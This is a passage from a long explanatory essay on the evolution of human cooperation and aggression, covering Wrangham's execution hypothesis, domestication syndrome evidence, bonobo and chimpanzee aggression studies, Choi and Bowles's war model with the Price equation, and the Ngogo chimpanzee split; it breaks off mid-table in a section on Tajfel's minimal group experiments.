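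The calculation assumes that the killers always choose the right man and that aggression has no advantages to offset the risk of being executed. Neither is likely, but Wrangham's hypothesis allows 300,000 years for the change, long enough for selection to work despite many mistakes. If anything, the fossil changes look slow for a process that could move so fast, which suggests that executions were very rare or that a quick temper was often useful.

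### Eight rival explanations

Wrangham compares his account with eight others using two tests. An explanation must show what stopped the strongest fighter from taking whatever he wanted, and why this happened in *Homo sapiens* but not in other human species, such as Neanderthals, which lack the anatomical changes that Wrangham interprets as signs of tameness.

Wrangham thinks several theories fail the first test. One is that women preferred gentle men as partners. Ben Gleeson and Geoff Kushnick support this theory with their finding that men are relatively shorter in societies where women have higher status, as we would expect if big, aggressive men had lost their advantage there. Wrangham replies that a violent male doesn't need to be chosen. Male chimpanzees and baboons routinely force females to mate, and he argues that women could have exercised much choice only after something else had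 restrained men.

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies cooperation, proposed instead that people had to find food together from about 400,000 years ago, and that nobody wanted a selfish partner. Wrangham objects that a rejected bully wouldn't go hungry, because he could take what the others had gathered, much as a male lion eats what lionesses have killed. A third theory attributes gentleness to the greater self-control that comes with a larger brain, but an alpha with excellent self-control would still benefit from attacking a challenger.

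Other theories have trouble with the second test. Sharing the work of raising children may have favoured tolerance, but proponents of this theory date the practice to nearly 2 million years ago, so it can't explain a change specific to *Homo sapiens*. Shared childcare doesn't guarantee peace between males either, since wolves help to raise each other's young and still fight over rank. Weapons would have made killing a bully easier, but people had well-made throwing spears by 400,000 years ago, and other human species had them too. Weapons also aren't necessary for killing, since chimpanzees kill without them.

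Genetic evidence suggests that the human population shrank between 200,000 and about 50,000 years ago, and wild apes and monkeys are no more tolerant where they live at higher density. Both findings count against the theory that crowding favoured people who could tolerate their neighbours. The remaining two theories rely on competition between groups, through genes or culture. Wrangham argues that groups don't need internal peace to succeed in war, since societies with more war also tend to have more violence between individuals.

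This leaves language-based conspiracy, which has weaknesses similar to those of the theories Wrangham rejects. He dismisses weapons because they came too early and other species had them. Nobody knows when complex language arose or how well Neanderthals spoke, so the same objections might turn out to apply to language. In his summary of the nine theories, he calls the timing of language speculative.

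Wrangham also has to explain why groups needed to kill at all. Lorenzo Del Savio and Matteo Mameli proposed in 2020 that people could have shunned bullies so effectively that aggression no longer benefited them. Wrangham answers that nobody has shown ostracism to work without the threat of death behind it. An exiled man can come back and take revenge. His answer seems right for a determined fighter, but ostracism might be enough for milder bullies, who would have been far more common.

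### Short faces and tame foxes

Behaviour doesn't fossilise, so Wrangham looks for physical changes that may accompany tameness. Domesticated mammals tend to share traits that their wild relatives lack, including shorter faces, smaller teeth, smaller brains and patches of white fur. Biologists call this the domestication syndrome. If breeding for tameness produces these traits, finding them in fossils would suggest that the animals had become tamer.

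The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old. They have shorter faces, smaller teeth and less prominent brow ridges than earlier humans. Skeletons later became lighter, and the differences between men and women shrank. Human brains began to shrink only in the last 30,000 years or so. Faces have continued to narrow, and men with narrower faces today tend to be less reactively aggressive.

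Injuries on ancient skeletons offer a more direct test, and so far they don't show a change in violence. One comparison found skull injuries in about 5 per cent of both Neanderthals and early modern humans. Wrangham calls this evidence inconclusive, because some injuries may have come from hunting and the thinner skulls of *Homo sapiens* may have broken more easily.

Most of the evidence linking tameness to the other traits comes from Belyaev's fox experiment. His team put a gloved hand into each cage, recorded how the fox reacted, and bred one line from the tamest animals and another from the most aggressive. Within a few generations, the tame foxes had shorter jaws, drooping ears and patchy coats, though nobody had selected for these traits.

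In 2020, Lord and colleagues argued that this result was misleading. The founding foxes came from a fur farm, not the wild, and some already had the traits the experiment was supposed to have produced. The team also searched the literature and found no species that met their definition of the syndrome. Melinda Zeder replied that finding the traits in the founding foxes doesn't count against the syndrome, since farmed foxes were already partly domesticated. Other biologists replied that Lord's definition was too narrow because it counted only traits that arise as genetic side effects of selection for tameness.

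Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, accept parts of both positions. They think the syndrome is real, but that captivity causes it by changing how animals reproduce. Captive males no longer have to fight for mates, so they lose the large teeth, horns and heavy skulls that helped them win. Captive females get regular food and protection from predators, but must be able to breed under stress.

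Gleeson and Wilson's best example is an experiment on wild grey rats, which Helen King and Henry Donaldson bred in captivity for 25 generations. The wild rats ran frantically about their cages and gnawed the wire, and only 6 of the 20 females bred. Their descendants became fertile and lost their fear of people, and some had patchy or white coats or short tails, although King and Donaldson had not tried to select for tameness. Gleeson and Wilson add that Belyaev's aggressive foxes also had traits of the syndrome, and that their skulls differed little from those of the tame line.

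These results make a short face weaker evidence of a mild temper. They are less of a problem for the execution hypothesis itself, because killing alpha males would also change how males compete for mates. If Gleeson and Wilson are right, the fossils from Jebel Irhoud suggest that fighting for mates had become less rewarding, which is close to what Wrangham wants to show. But many other changes could also have made fighting less rewarding. Wrangham grants that the human traits could be a series of separate adaptations that have nothing to do with aggression.

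### The genetic evidence

In 2014, Adam Wilkins, Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed a biological mechanism for the syndrome. Neural crest cells spread through the early embryo and help form the face, teeth, skin pigment and adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. If tame animals have fewer of these cells, or if the cells move more slowly, the animals will be less easily alarmed and may also have shorter faces and white patches as a by-product.

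Rubio and Summers (2022) tested this idea in *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome* by comparing 14 domesticated mammals and the bonobo with a wild relative of each. They looked at 11 genes that guide neural crest cells. In 10 of them, selection had favoured changes to the protein at more sites in the domesticated animals than in the wild ones. The same was true of only 3 of the 11 control genes.

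The main evidence in humans concerns BAZ1B, a gene that regulates many of the genes that control neural crest cells. Zanella and colleagues reported in 2019 that the genetic differences between modern humans and both Neanderthals and Denisovans affect this network of genes in the direction the theory predicts. A later analysis suggested that selection began to favour the modern versions of such genes between 500,000 and 300,000 years ago, which fits Wrangham's dates.

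The findings show that selection acted on these genes, but not that it favoured tameness. Neural crest cells help to build antlers, canine teeth, the voice box and much of the hormone system, so Gleeson and Wilson argue that almost any large change in how animals compete or breed will affect them. The genes may also have changed because a different face was useful for reasons unrelated to tameness. Even if selection did favour calmer people, the genetic evidence can't show whether executions were the cause.

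### Cooperation before 300,000 years ago

Planer thinks humans were already cooperating in complex ways before 300,000 years ago, which we wouldn't expect if men had still been as quick to fight as chimpanzees until about then. People at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a site in Israel about 780,000 years old, kept fires going, butchered animals as large as elephants, and ate dozens of kinds of plants. They had to gather some of these, such as prickly water-lily nuts, under water, then dry and roast them. Planer doubts people could have organised all this, or taught it to their children, while bullies ruled the camp. He also thinks they must have had an early form of language, which they could have used to discuss troublemakers.

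Wrangham allows that earlier humans may have shared food, divided work between the sexes and had a simple form of language, but he argues that only planned killing could abolish the alpha male. In his account of *Homo heidelbergensis*, an alpha could still cooperate when it suited him, and an elephant would have provided plenty of meat for everyone. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with Gesher Benot Ya'aqov. But if so much cooperation was possible under an alpha, gentleness was less important to human success than Wrangham suggests.

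Planer offers two alternatives in which executions still play a part but the change does not start suddenly. In one, reactive aggression began to decline more than 780,000 years ago and kept falling as language slowly improved. Smaller teeth and smaller differences between the sexes in earlier human species would fit this. In the other, people first became better at controlling their anger, perhaps because hunters with stabbing spears had to keep still near their prey. People came to feel less anger only later, as coalitions grew more dangerous to quick-tempered people.

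Wrangham acknowledges another difficulty with his dates. In his account, sophisticated language came first and made the killings possible. Other researchers think self-domestication came first, because language needed a tolerant species to develop. Each could have strengthened the other once both had begun, but Wrangham has no explanation for why our ancestors' language would have improved before they became tamer.

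McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, doubts that language is a good explanation. Neanderthals had brains of similar size to ours, made similar tools for much of their history and wore beads, so they may well have had language, yet their faces stayed heavy. Human faces also kept shrinking long after language appeared, and some of the change seems to have sped up in the last 12,000 years or so. McCall argues that a good explanation must cover these later changes too.

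McCall proposes that the cause was population density, through its effect on marriage. Where a few men have several wives, many young men have none, and they compete violently. McCall used Lewis Binford's data on hunter-gatherers, leaving out societies that lived mainly by fishing, and found that polygamy was much less common where people lived closer together. For each additional person per square kilometre, his model predicts that the percentage of polygamous marriages falls by 74 per cent and the gap between men's and women's ages at first marriage falls by 43 per cent.

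Wrangham's hypothesis can account for the late changes, because foragers were still executing people in recent times, so the selection would have continued. McCall's own explanation has two gaps: his analysis measures marriage rather than aggression, and he concedes that estimates of population density in the distant past are poor. If the genetic evidence that the population shrank between 200,000 and 50,000 years ago is right, his explanation would also predict more competition for wives while faces were becoming more lightly built.

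### Are bonobos really tamer?

Bonobos matter to this argument because they are the best-known example of self-domestication in a wild animal. They have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains than chimpanzees, and they play more. In 2012, Brian Hare, Victoria Wobber and Wrangham suggested that this began when the ancestors of bonobos became isolated south of the Congo River, where there were no gorillas to compete with for food. On this theory, females could then spend more time together and join forces against aggressive males, who fathered fewer offspring as a result. If so, male bonobos should be less aggressive than male chimpanzees, and aggression should not help them mate.

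In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found the opposite on both points. They studied three bonobo communities at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo and two chimpanzee communities at Gombe in Tanzania. Observers followed one male at a time, all day, and noted each push, bite and chase. According to The New York Times (2024), they watched 12 male bonobos and 14 male chimpanzees for a total of 9,300 hours. The roughly threefold difference mentioned earlier (2.8 times) comes from this study. Bonobo males attacked other males more often even when the researchers counted only physical contact. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more.

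However, bonobo attacks almost always involved one male against another, while chimpanzees often ganged up. Male bonobos were also less aggressive towards females than male chimpanzees. Mouginot suggests that chimpanzees avoid fighting one-on-one because the victim may return with allies or refuse to join his attacker on the next border patrol. Male bonobos don't form such alliances, so they risk less by attacking. If she is right, fear of a coalition can restrain individual males, as the execution hypothesis requires, but it has done so in chimpanzees, which, unlike bonobos, still have violent alphas.

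The difference could reflect local conditions, because it came from only 26 males in five communities. The zoo study by Bryon and colleagues, published in March 2026, covered more groups and reduced differences in food and habitat. It included 88 bonobos in 13 groups and 101 chimpanzees in nine, and Nautilus' *Bonobos May Not Be the Peaceful Apes We Imagined* (2026) reports that observers recorded 3,243 aggressive incidents. After accounting for group size and sex ratio, the researchers found no difference between the species in overall or physical aggression. But male chimpanzees more often attacked females, while female bonobos more often attacked males.

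The zoo results therefore don't confirm that male bonobos fight more than male chimpanzees, but they don't support the idea that male bonobos fight less, either. According to the University of Antwerp's *The "peaceful bonobo" myth may be overstated*, some bonobo groups were among the most aggressive in the study and others among the least, so an observer who knew only one group could easily get the wrong idea of the species.

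Female bonobos can also be very violent. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Kjærland and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by resident females on an adult male. Five females took part, according to Live Science's *Bonobos are just as aggressive as chimps, but there's a key difference*. Nearly the whole group was present, including some of the male's close maternal relatives, and nobody helped him. This single case fits poorly with the picture of a peaceful ape, but it shows that females can overpower a male together, which is the mechanism Hare and his colleagues proposed.

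Hare praised Mouginot's study and told The New York Times that parts of the self-domestication hypothesis "clearly need refinement". He suggested that researchers consider different kinds of aggression separately, but maintained that the central contrast remains because "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." There may now be an exception. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* reports a deadly encounter between groups, though it describes intense aggression as rarer in bonobos than in chimpanzees.

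Hare defends the claim that bonobos are less deadly, but the self-domestication hypothesis is about reactive aggression. Many of the killings seen in chimpanzees but not bonobos happen in planned raids on neighbours, which are proactive. The quick fights between males that Mouginot counted are much closer to what self-domestication should have reduced, and bonobos have many of them. Male bonobos are less aggressive towards females, which is better evidence for Hare, although some of that difference may arise because they use planned coercion less often.

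Wrangham infers a milder temper from the shorter faces and smaller teeth of human fossils, yet bonobos have both and fight no less than chimpanzees. People do fight far less than either ape, so something must have reduced human reactive aggression, and executing bullies remains a plausible cause. But the fossils are poor evidence of when this happened, and without a date it is much harder to link the change to language or to the origin of our species.

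## Did war make humans cooperative?

Charles Darwin offered another explanation for human goodness. He thought tribes whose members were brave and loyal to one another would defeat other tribes and so spread these qualities. On this view, kindness within groups and violence between them evolved together. Computer models show that this could have happened if early groups fought often enough and differed enough in their genes. But chimpanzees also kill their neighbours and are much less cooperative than people, so war can't be the whole explanation.

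Darwin's idea faces a free-rider problem. Suppose a band posts a guard every night. The guard loses sleep and may be the first to die in a raid, while a man who never takes a turn is just as safe as everyone else. Biologists call behaviour altruistic when it lowers a person's expected number of offspring and raises other people's. Selection within a group works against such behaviour, because the free rider tends to leave more children than the guard. Altruism can still spread by group selection, in which a trait becomes more common because groups with more of it do better than other groups.

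Hostility to outsiders is also a disadvantage to the individual, who risks injury and misses chances to trade or to get help in a bad year. Parochial altruism is the combination of making sacrifices for one's own group and being hostile to outsiders.

### Four kinds of forager

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated a population of foragers to see whether two such costly traits could spread. Each forager has two hypothetical genes. One makes the forager an altruist or a non-altruist, and the other makes the forager parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders, or tolerant. This gives four types:

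| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Contributes to the group and fights for it | Contributes to the group and trades with outsiders |
| **Non-altruist** | Hostile to outsiders, but won't risk death in a fight | Contributes nothing and trades with outsiders |

Each altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share equally. The altruist's own share is less than 0.001, so the altruist loses about 0.009. But if everyone contributes, each member receives 0.02 and ends up 0.01 better off.

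When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group, or 0.026 if all 26 are tolerant. Parochial people gain nothing. In a peaceful world, a person therefore loses more by being hostile than by being altruistic.

Neither altruism nor parochialism can spread alone. Tolerant altruists make sacrifices to help others but never fight, so their group wins no land. Parochial non-altruists start quarrels and lose the benefits of trade, but leave the fighting to others. Only parochial altruists win wars, and their victories can make up for the disadvantages both traits otherwise bring.

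### How a war starts

*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) lists the steps of the simulation. Suppose group A is 40 per cent tolerant and 50 per cent parochial altruists, while group B is 60 per cent tolerant and 30 per cent parochial altruists.

1. The meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − (0.4 × 0.6), or 76 per cent.
2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference in their shares of parochial altruists, here 20 per cent.
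3. Group A, which has more fighters, wins the war with probability ½ + (½ × 0.2), or 60 per cent. Otherwise the war is a draw.
4. Each fighter on either side dies with a probability of 14 per cent. If group B loses, each of its remaining members dies with probability 2.5 × 0.2, or 50 per cent.
5. Children of the winning group take the places of the dead in both groups.

In this model, evenly matched groups never go to war, much as chimpanzees attack only when they have the advantage. As the two sides become more unequal, war becomes more likely and more of the losers die.

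The survivors then pair up at random within their group, and those with higher payoffs have more children. A child inherits each gene from either parent with equal probability, so the rules don't link altruism to hostility. Every generation, a quarter of each group moves to another group. The simulation has 20 groups of 26 people. The 26 are a single generation, so each group represents about 78 people, or roughly three bands. The simulation starts with only tolerant non-altruists and runs for 50,000 generations.

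### Two stable states

The population spent most of its time in one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochials | about 15% | about 85% |
| People who are both | 4% | about two-thirds |
| Meetings that turn hostile | 24% | about three-quarters |

Chance events occasionally moved the population from one state to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike state, war killed 3.6 per cent of the population each generation. Choi and Bowles compare this with an estimate from archaeology and anthropology that is more than three times as high, so the model's results don't depend on an implausible amount of war.

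A parochial altruist would usually leave more offspring by becoming tolerant or selfish, even though this would make the group more likely to lose a war. The type survives because parochial altruists tend to fight groups that have fewer of them. The winners' children then replace the losers, and many of these children inherit the traits that won the war.

In the model, wars were most common when 40 to 70 per cent of the population were parochial altruists. Above that range, wars were less common because most groups were strong and therefore evenly matched. If the model is right, a quiet period in the archaeological record doesn't prove that people were peaceful by nature.

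Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruism rarer, because both reduce the differences between groups. Deadlier defeats made it more common, as did a variant of the model in which the victorious fighters have children with the survivors of the losing group.

That variant points to a weakness in the main model, which assumes that only altruists fight. Real warriors can gain captives and prestige, as the comparison with chimpanzees showed. If these rewards are large enough, selfish men will fight too, and war will no longer favour altruism in particular. Choi and Bowles also say they have no evidence that the two genes exist. They show only that such a predisposition could have evolved alongside war.

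### The Price equation

An equation published by George Price in 1970 separates the effects of selection between groups from those of selection within them. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, applies it to altruism in a population of constant size:

Δp = var(pⱼ) × βG + E{var(pᵢⱼ)} × βᵢ

- **Δp** is the change, over one generation, in the share of altruists in the whole population.
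- **var(pⱼ)** is the variance between groups, which measures how much they differ in their share of altruists.
- **βG** is how strongly a group's average number of surviving offspring per member rises with its share of altruists.
- **E{var(pᵢⱼ)}** is the average variance within groups. It is zero if every group consists entirely of altruists or entirely of non-altruists.
- **βᵢ** is the effect on a person's own offspring of being an altruist. It is negative, because altruism is costly.

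Altruism spreads when the first product is larger than the loss from the second. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two groups of 100. Everyone does better in a group with more altruists, but in each group an altruist has 0.2 fewer offspring than a non-altruist:

| | Altruists now | Others now | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per other | Altruists next | Others next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
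| Group A | 80 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 96 | 28 |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 12 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | | 108 | 92 |

The share of altruists falls from 80 to 77 per cent in group A and from 20 to 16 per cent in group B. In the whole population it rises from 50 to 54 per cent, because group A grows while group B shrinks.

The equation gives the same answer. Each group's share of altruists is 0.3 away from the overall share of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.3², or 0.09. Group A averages 1.24 offspring per member and group B 0.76. Dividing that difference of 0.48 by the 0.6 difference in their shares of altruists makes βG 0.8. The variance within each group is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and βᵢ is −0.2. So:

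Δp = (0.09 × 0.8) − (0.16 × 0.2) = 0.072 − 0.032 = 0.04

Now suppose that the groups start with 60 and 40 altruists instead, and that the costs and benefits stay the same:

Δp = (0.01 × 0.8) − (0.24 × 0.2) = 0.008 − 0.048 = −0.04

Altruists now fall from 50 to 46 per cent of the population because the groups have become too similar for competition between them to offset altruists' losses within each group.

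Even in the first case, the rise can't last by itself. Altruists are losing ground within both groups, so non-altruists would eventually take over unless something kept renewing the differences between groups. In Bowles's model, war helps do this by eliminating losing groups and letting the winners expand and divide.

### How much war would it take?

Geneticists measure differences between groups with FST, the share of all genetic variance that lies between groups rather than within them. Rearranging the Price equation gives the condition for altruism to spread:

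FST ÷ (1 − FST) > −βᵢ ÷ βG

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, so altruism spreads only if FST is above 0.2. FST was 0.36 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Across 18 estimates for hunter-gatherers, Bowles found a median of 0.075. Real groups are much more alike than groups A and B in the table, so altruism can spread among them only if altruists lose little by it or it makes a big difference to the group.

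Bowles argues that war made a big enough difference. In his model, a group that fights a decisive war either disappears or takes the loser's land and splits into two. The largest cost of altruism that can still spread is:

c\* = 2kλA × [FST ÷ (1 − FST) + 1 ÷ n]

Here n is the number of people in a group, k is the chance that the group fights a decisive war in a given generation, and λA is how much a larger share of altruists raises its chance of surviving. The 1 ÷ n term accounts for the small benefit an altruist gets from making his own group safer. Half the groups in a war lose, so k is twice the share of deaths caused by war.

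Bowles collected 15 archaeological and eight ethnographic estimates of the share of adult deaths caused by war. The average was 14 per cent. The archaeological figures ranged from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46 per cent at a site in Nubia, though the figure for another site nearby was 3 per cent.

With this average, the median FST, groups of 26 and Bowles's assumed value of 2 for λA, the formula implies that an altruist could have up to about 13 per cent fewer expected offspring and the trait would still spread. Without competition between groups, even a 3 per cent reduction would shrink altruists from 90 to 10 per cent of a group in 150 generations. To offset that reduction, war would have to cause about 3 per cent of deaths at the median FST, or about 5 per cent if FST were 0.04.

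Bowles tested the formula on Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, where FST is 0.04. War caused about 21 per cent of deaths among the Murngin, enough to offset a fitness loss of 0.133 from altruism. Among the more peaceful Anbara, it caused 4.5 per cent, enough to offset a loss of 0.029.

The least certain number in the calculation is λA, which nobody can measure for hunter-gatherers. A value of 2 means that if one group has 10 percentage points more altruists than its opponent, the opponent can expect about 1.5 times as many deaths. If the true value were 1, every maximum cost above would be halved. Courage may also have mattered less than surprise or numbers in a dawn raid. Bowles accepts that his results show only that war could have spread altruism, not that it did.

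### When customs compete

People also inherit customs, and these can differ between neighbouring groups far more than genes do. A woman who marries into another band brings her genes with her but may adopt its rules on sharing food. Marriage between groups therefore makes them more alike genetically without necessarily weakening their customs. For this reason, Bowles thinks his model applies even more strongly to culture.

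Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study how culture evolves, developed this version of the theory. In their account, groups with strong norms of loyalty and mutual aid beat groups without them, and the norms spread. The losers may join the winners or copy them, so cultural group selection is possible even where wars rarely destroy a whole people.

The new customs could then have changed human genes. In a society with strict norms, people who readily conform get into less trouble, so selection would favour docility. Wrangham accepts that culture can change genes, citing the evolution of adults' ability to drink milk. But he knows of no documented case in which competition between group cultures led to genetic change.

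Wrangham also doubts that competition between cultures began early enough. He thinks humans started to become tamer more than 300,000 years ago. The culture of that time included the first known use of ochre and new methods of making stone tools, but nobody knows whether people had group norms. Proponents of the cultural theory say it is a more likely explanation if docility evolved within the last 150,000 years. Wrangham's earlier date is a problem for their theory only if it is correct, and the fossil evidence for it is weak. He accepts that competition between cultures may have sped up a change that executions had begun.

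### Chimpanzees and the case against war

The genetic version faces a stronger objection. Chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers die in attacks by neighbouring groups at rates of the same order of magnitude, and chimpanzee communities differ from each other genetically as much as human groups do, or slightly more. Wrangham argues that if war and genetic differences between groups were enough to make humans cooperative and gentle, they should have made chimpanzees so too.

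Bowles had noticed both similarities and suggested that the same process might operate in other animals. Male chimpanzees patrol and raid together, so the process may have produced some cooperation among them, but it hasn't made them gentle. A defender of the theory would have to name something else that humans had and chimpanzees lacked, such as language or shared norms, which would bring the theory closer to the cultural version or to Wrangham's.

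Wrangham also thinks that human groups are too open and too long-lived for group selection to work well. Over the generations, outsiders constantly join both bands and whole societies. Bowles's model allows for migration, since it uses measured genetic differences between groups. The rarity of group extinction is a bigger problem for the model, because it converts many small raids into an equivalent number of wars that wipe out the losers. A raid that kills two men and takes no land may do much less to spread the winners' genes than this conversion assumes.

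Wrangham also objects that groups don't need internal peace to fight well, since societies with more war tend to have more violence among their own members too. Chimpanzees have violent alpha males, yet their conflicts between groups are the most lethal known in any non-human primate. In a comparison of 15 monkey species, males did not groom each other more in species with more conflict between groups, though females did.

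These findings are evidence against the idea that war made people gentle, but weaker evidence against the idea Choi and Bowles modelled, that war made people willing to die for each other. A man can be quick to hit his brother and still defend him in a raid. War may also cause some of the violence at home by training boys to fight, in which case the correlation reflects upbringing rather than which groups won in the past.

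### Is Wrangham describing group selection?

In another paper, Wrangham writes that attempts to explain cooperation by group selection are "generally considered unsuccessful". In his own account, good behaviour protects people from punishment, so it isn't really a sacrifice.

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, who has defended group selection since the 1970s, admires *The Goodness Paradox* but thinks that Wrangham relies on group selection "in every way except using the words". For Wilson, a group is whatever set of individuals the behaviour affects, whether that is a band, a tribe or a clique of schoolboys who are honest with each other and cheat their teachers.

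Wrangham's clearest case is chimpanzee raiding. His book describes how males at Ngogo, in Uganda, killed or fatally wounded 18 members of neighbouring communities over ten years. Their community then expanded into the area where most of the killings had happened. The attackers took the risk, even if it was small, and the whole community gained the land. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* supports the claim that the community benefited. After the expansion, Ngogo females had more offspring and more of their infants survived, probably because they had more food and fewer dangerous neighbours.

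Wilson applies the same reasoning to executions. As in the ambush example, the men who stay at home are rid of the bully without taking any risk. Language and weapons made killing less risky, but in Wilson's view group selection still operates, and the lower risk makes selection between groups stronger relative to selection within them.

The killers need not be generous, either. Wilson describes how his former student Omar Eldakar modelled groups in which individuals could be selfish or altruistic and could punish selfishness or ignore it. Altruists who punished died out because altruism and punishing both put them at a disadvantage. The survivors were altruists who didn't punish and selfish individuals who punished other selfish individuals.

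One of Wilson's examples is weaker than he suggests. He quotes a passage in which Wrangham summarizes the archaeologist Curtis Marean's proposal that groups became cooperative as a result of fighting over rich territories, and asks whether there could be a clearer description of group selection. In his paper on rival hypotheses, Wrangham classifies an argument of this kind as group selection and rejects it.

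Much of the dispute is about what "group selection" means. Wilson himself notes that some biologists treat it as equivalent to other theories of social evolution, seen from a different perspective. Under his broad definition, executing a bully involves group selection whenever the executioners do worse than the men who stayed at home. Wrangham mainly means the narrower kind, in which whole bands or tribes replace each other.

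But part of the disagreement is factual. If the men who killed a bully gained more than other men in their group, perhaps by taking his mates, ordinary selection within the group would explain the killing. If they gained no more than anyone else, something must have made up for the risk, such as praise from the others or the success of groups that had such men.

### The Ngogo split

The chimpanzees whose conquests Wilson cites later split permanently into two groups, and one began killing members of the other. They belonged to the Ngogo community in Kibale National Park, which researchers have observed since 1995. With about 200 members, it was the largest known group of wild chimpanzees. Aaron Sandel and his colleagues reported the split and the killings in *Science* in April 2026. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, this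 is the first clearly documented permanent split in wild chimpanzees.

For two decades the community contained two loose clusters, the Western and the Central, whose members groomed, patrolled and mated with each other. On 24 June 2015, a Western party heard Central chimpanzees nearby and fell silent. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'* reports that the Western chimpanzees then ran away and the Central ones chased them. The clusters avoided each other for the next six weeks. By 2017 they were using largely separate territories, and by 2018 they had no social ties left with each other.

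The first victim was Errol, a young Central male whom five Western males attacked in 2018 (Nicioli, 2026, *Chimpanzees in Uganda are in a 'civil war'*). By the end of 2024, Western chimpanzees had killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants. The true number may be higher, because another 14 adolescent or adult Central males disappeared without showing signs of illness. Further deaths in 2025 and 2026 raised the confirmed total to 28, according to a Reuters report cited in Pulse Uganda's *World researchers stunned as Ugandan chimpanzees launch vicious 'civil war' in Kibaale*.

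Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) puts the Central group's death rate at 3,376 per 100,000 a year, more than 30 times the median of about 100 for other chimpanzee populations. As with Kahama at Gombe, this rate covers one small group during its worst years. It also appears to include the infants, because 24 deaths in seven years among roughly 100 chimpanzees gives about the same figure. Counting only the deaths of the seven adult males would give about 1,000.

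The Western group, which did the attacking, was the smaller one. When the split was complete, it had 83 members, including about 10 mature males, while the Central group had 107, including about 30. Sandel told Nicioli that the Western chimpanzees probably had the advantage because they had become cohesive early. This fits Darwin's idea that groups whose members stick together win fights, though it is only one case. It fits the genetic theory less well, because the two groups had been interbreeding until 2015 and may have differed little genetically, unless relatives mostly stayed on the same side.

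Down To Earth's *When bonds break* lists several causes the researchers suggest for the split. Five adult males and one adult female died in 2014 and 2015, and some of them may have linked the two clusters. A new alpha male took over in 2015. In 2017, a respiratory epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees, including one of the last males with ties to both sides. The epidemic came too late to have started the split but may have completed it. Competition for food and mates in such a large community may also have strained relationships.

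Sandel and his colleagues suggest that broken relationships may play a larger part in human conflict than scholars often assume, and cultural differences a smaller one. Many explanations of war rely on cultural markers, such as religion, language or ethnicity, that people use to tell who belongs to which side. The Ngogo chimpanzees had no such markers, yet changing relationships divided them into groups whose members killed former companions.

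Michael Wilson, the primatologist who wrote *Violent Cousins* with Glowacki, told Mongabay that changing relationships were clearly important but that something must have caused the change. He suspects competition over territory or food, or the ages and kinship of the males. Sandel's first impression is that food was not short, but his team is still investigating. Bashir Hangi of the Uganda Wildlife Authority also told Xinhua (*Human-like social split identified behind chimpanzee deaths in Uganda's Kibale Park*) that researchers had identified no single definitive cause.

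Scientists also disagree about whether to call it a civil war. Michael Wilson prefers "a group fission followed by fighting", because neither side was trying to hold the community together. Sandel has used the term in interviews, but said in his university's statement, "I would caution against anyone calling this a civil war."

The only earlier case is the split between Kasekela and Kahama at Gombe in the 1970s. Some primatologists doubted that it was natural, because researchers had been feeding the chimpanzees bananas. Nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo, so the new case is much stronger evidence that such splits can happen without human interference. But two cases can't show which conditions cause them, and researchers may wait a long time for a third, because genetic evidence suggests that these splits happen about once every 500 years. Division into groups also doesn't lead to killing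 in every ape species. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* notes that bonobos live in distinct groups too, yet often form tolerant and cooperative associations with their neighbours.

The Ngogo killings show that chimpanzees can turn on former companions without any cultural markers, but they can't show that such markers matter less in human wars. The chimpanzees on both sides had known each other for years, whereas most soldiers have never met the people they are fighting. The researchers say that culture is essential for large-scale cooperation. A quarrel between former friends might start a human war, but a government needs markers such as a flag, a language or a religion to persuade a million strangers to fight.

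## Does loyalty to one's own group require hostility to others?

In Choi and Bowles's model of early war, loyalty to the group and hostility to outsiders spread together because neither could spread alone. People today are often loyal to their group without being hostile to others. They favour members of their own group even when an experimenter created it minutes earlier, but they seldom harm another group if they can help their own without harming anyone. They become more willing to harm another group when it threatens them, and less willing to share with it when there isn't enough for everyone.

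### Groups made from dots and paintings

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how little it takes to make people discriminate. He and his colleagues reported their first experiments in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Boys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots they saw on a screen, or chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters privately told each boy that his answers put him in a certain group, such as the overestimators or the Klee group, although they had assigned him at random. Psychologists call such a group minimal because its members have no history or shared interest and don't know who else belongs to it.

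Each boy then divided money between two other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. He could not give any to himself. He had to choose from a fixed list of paired amounts, and one such list included these options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
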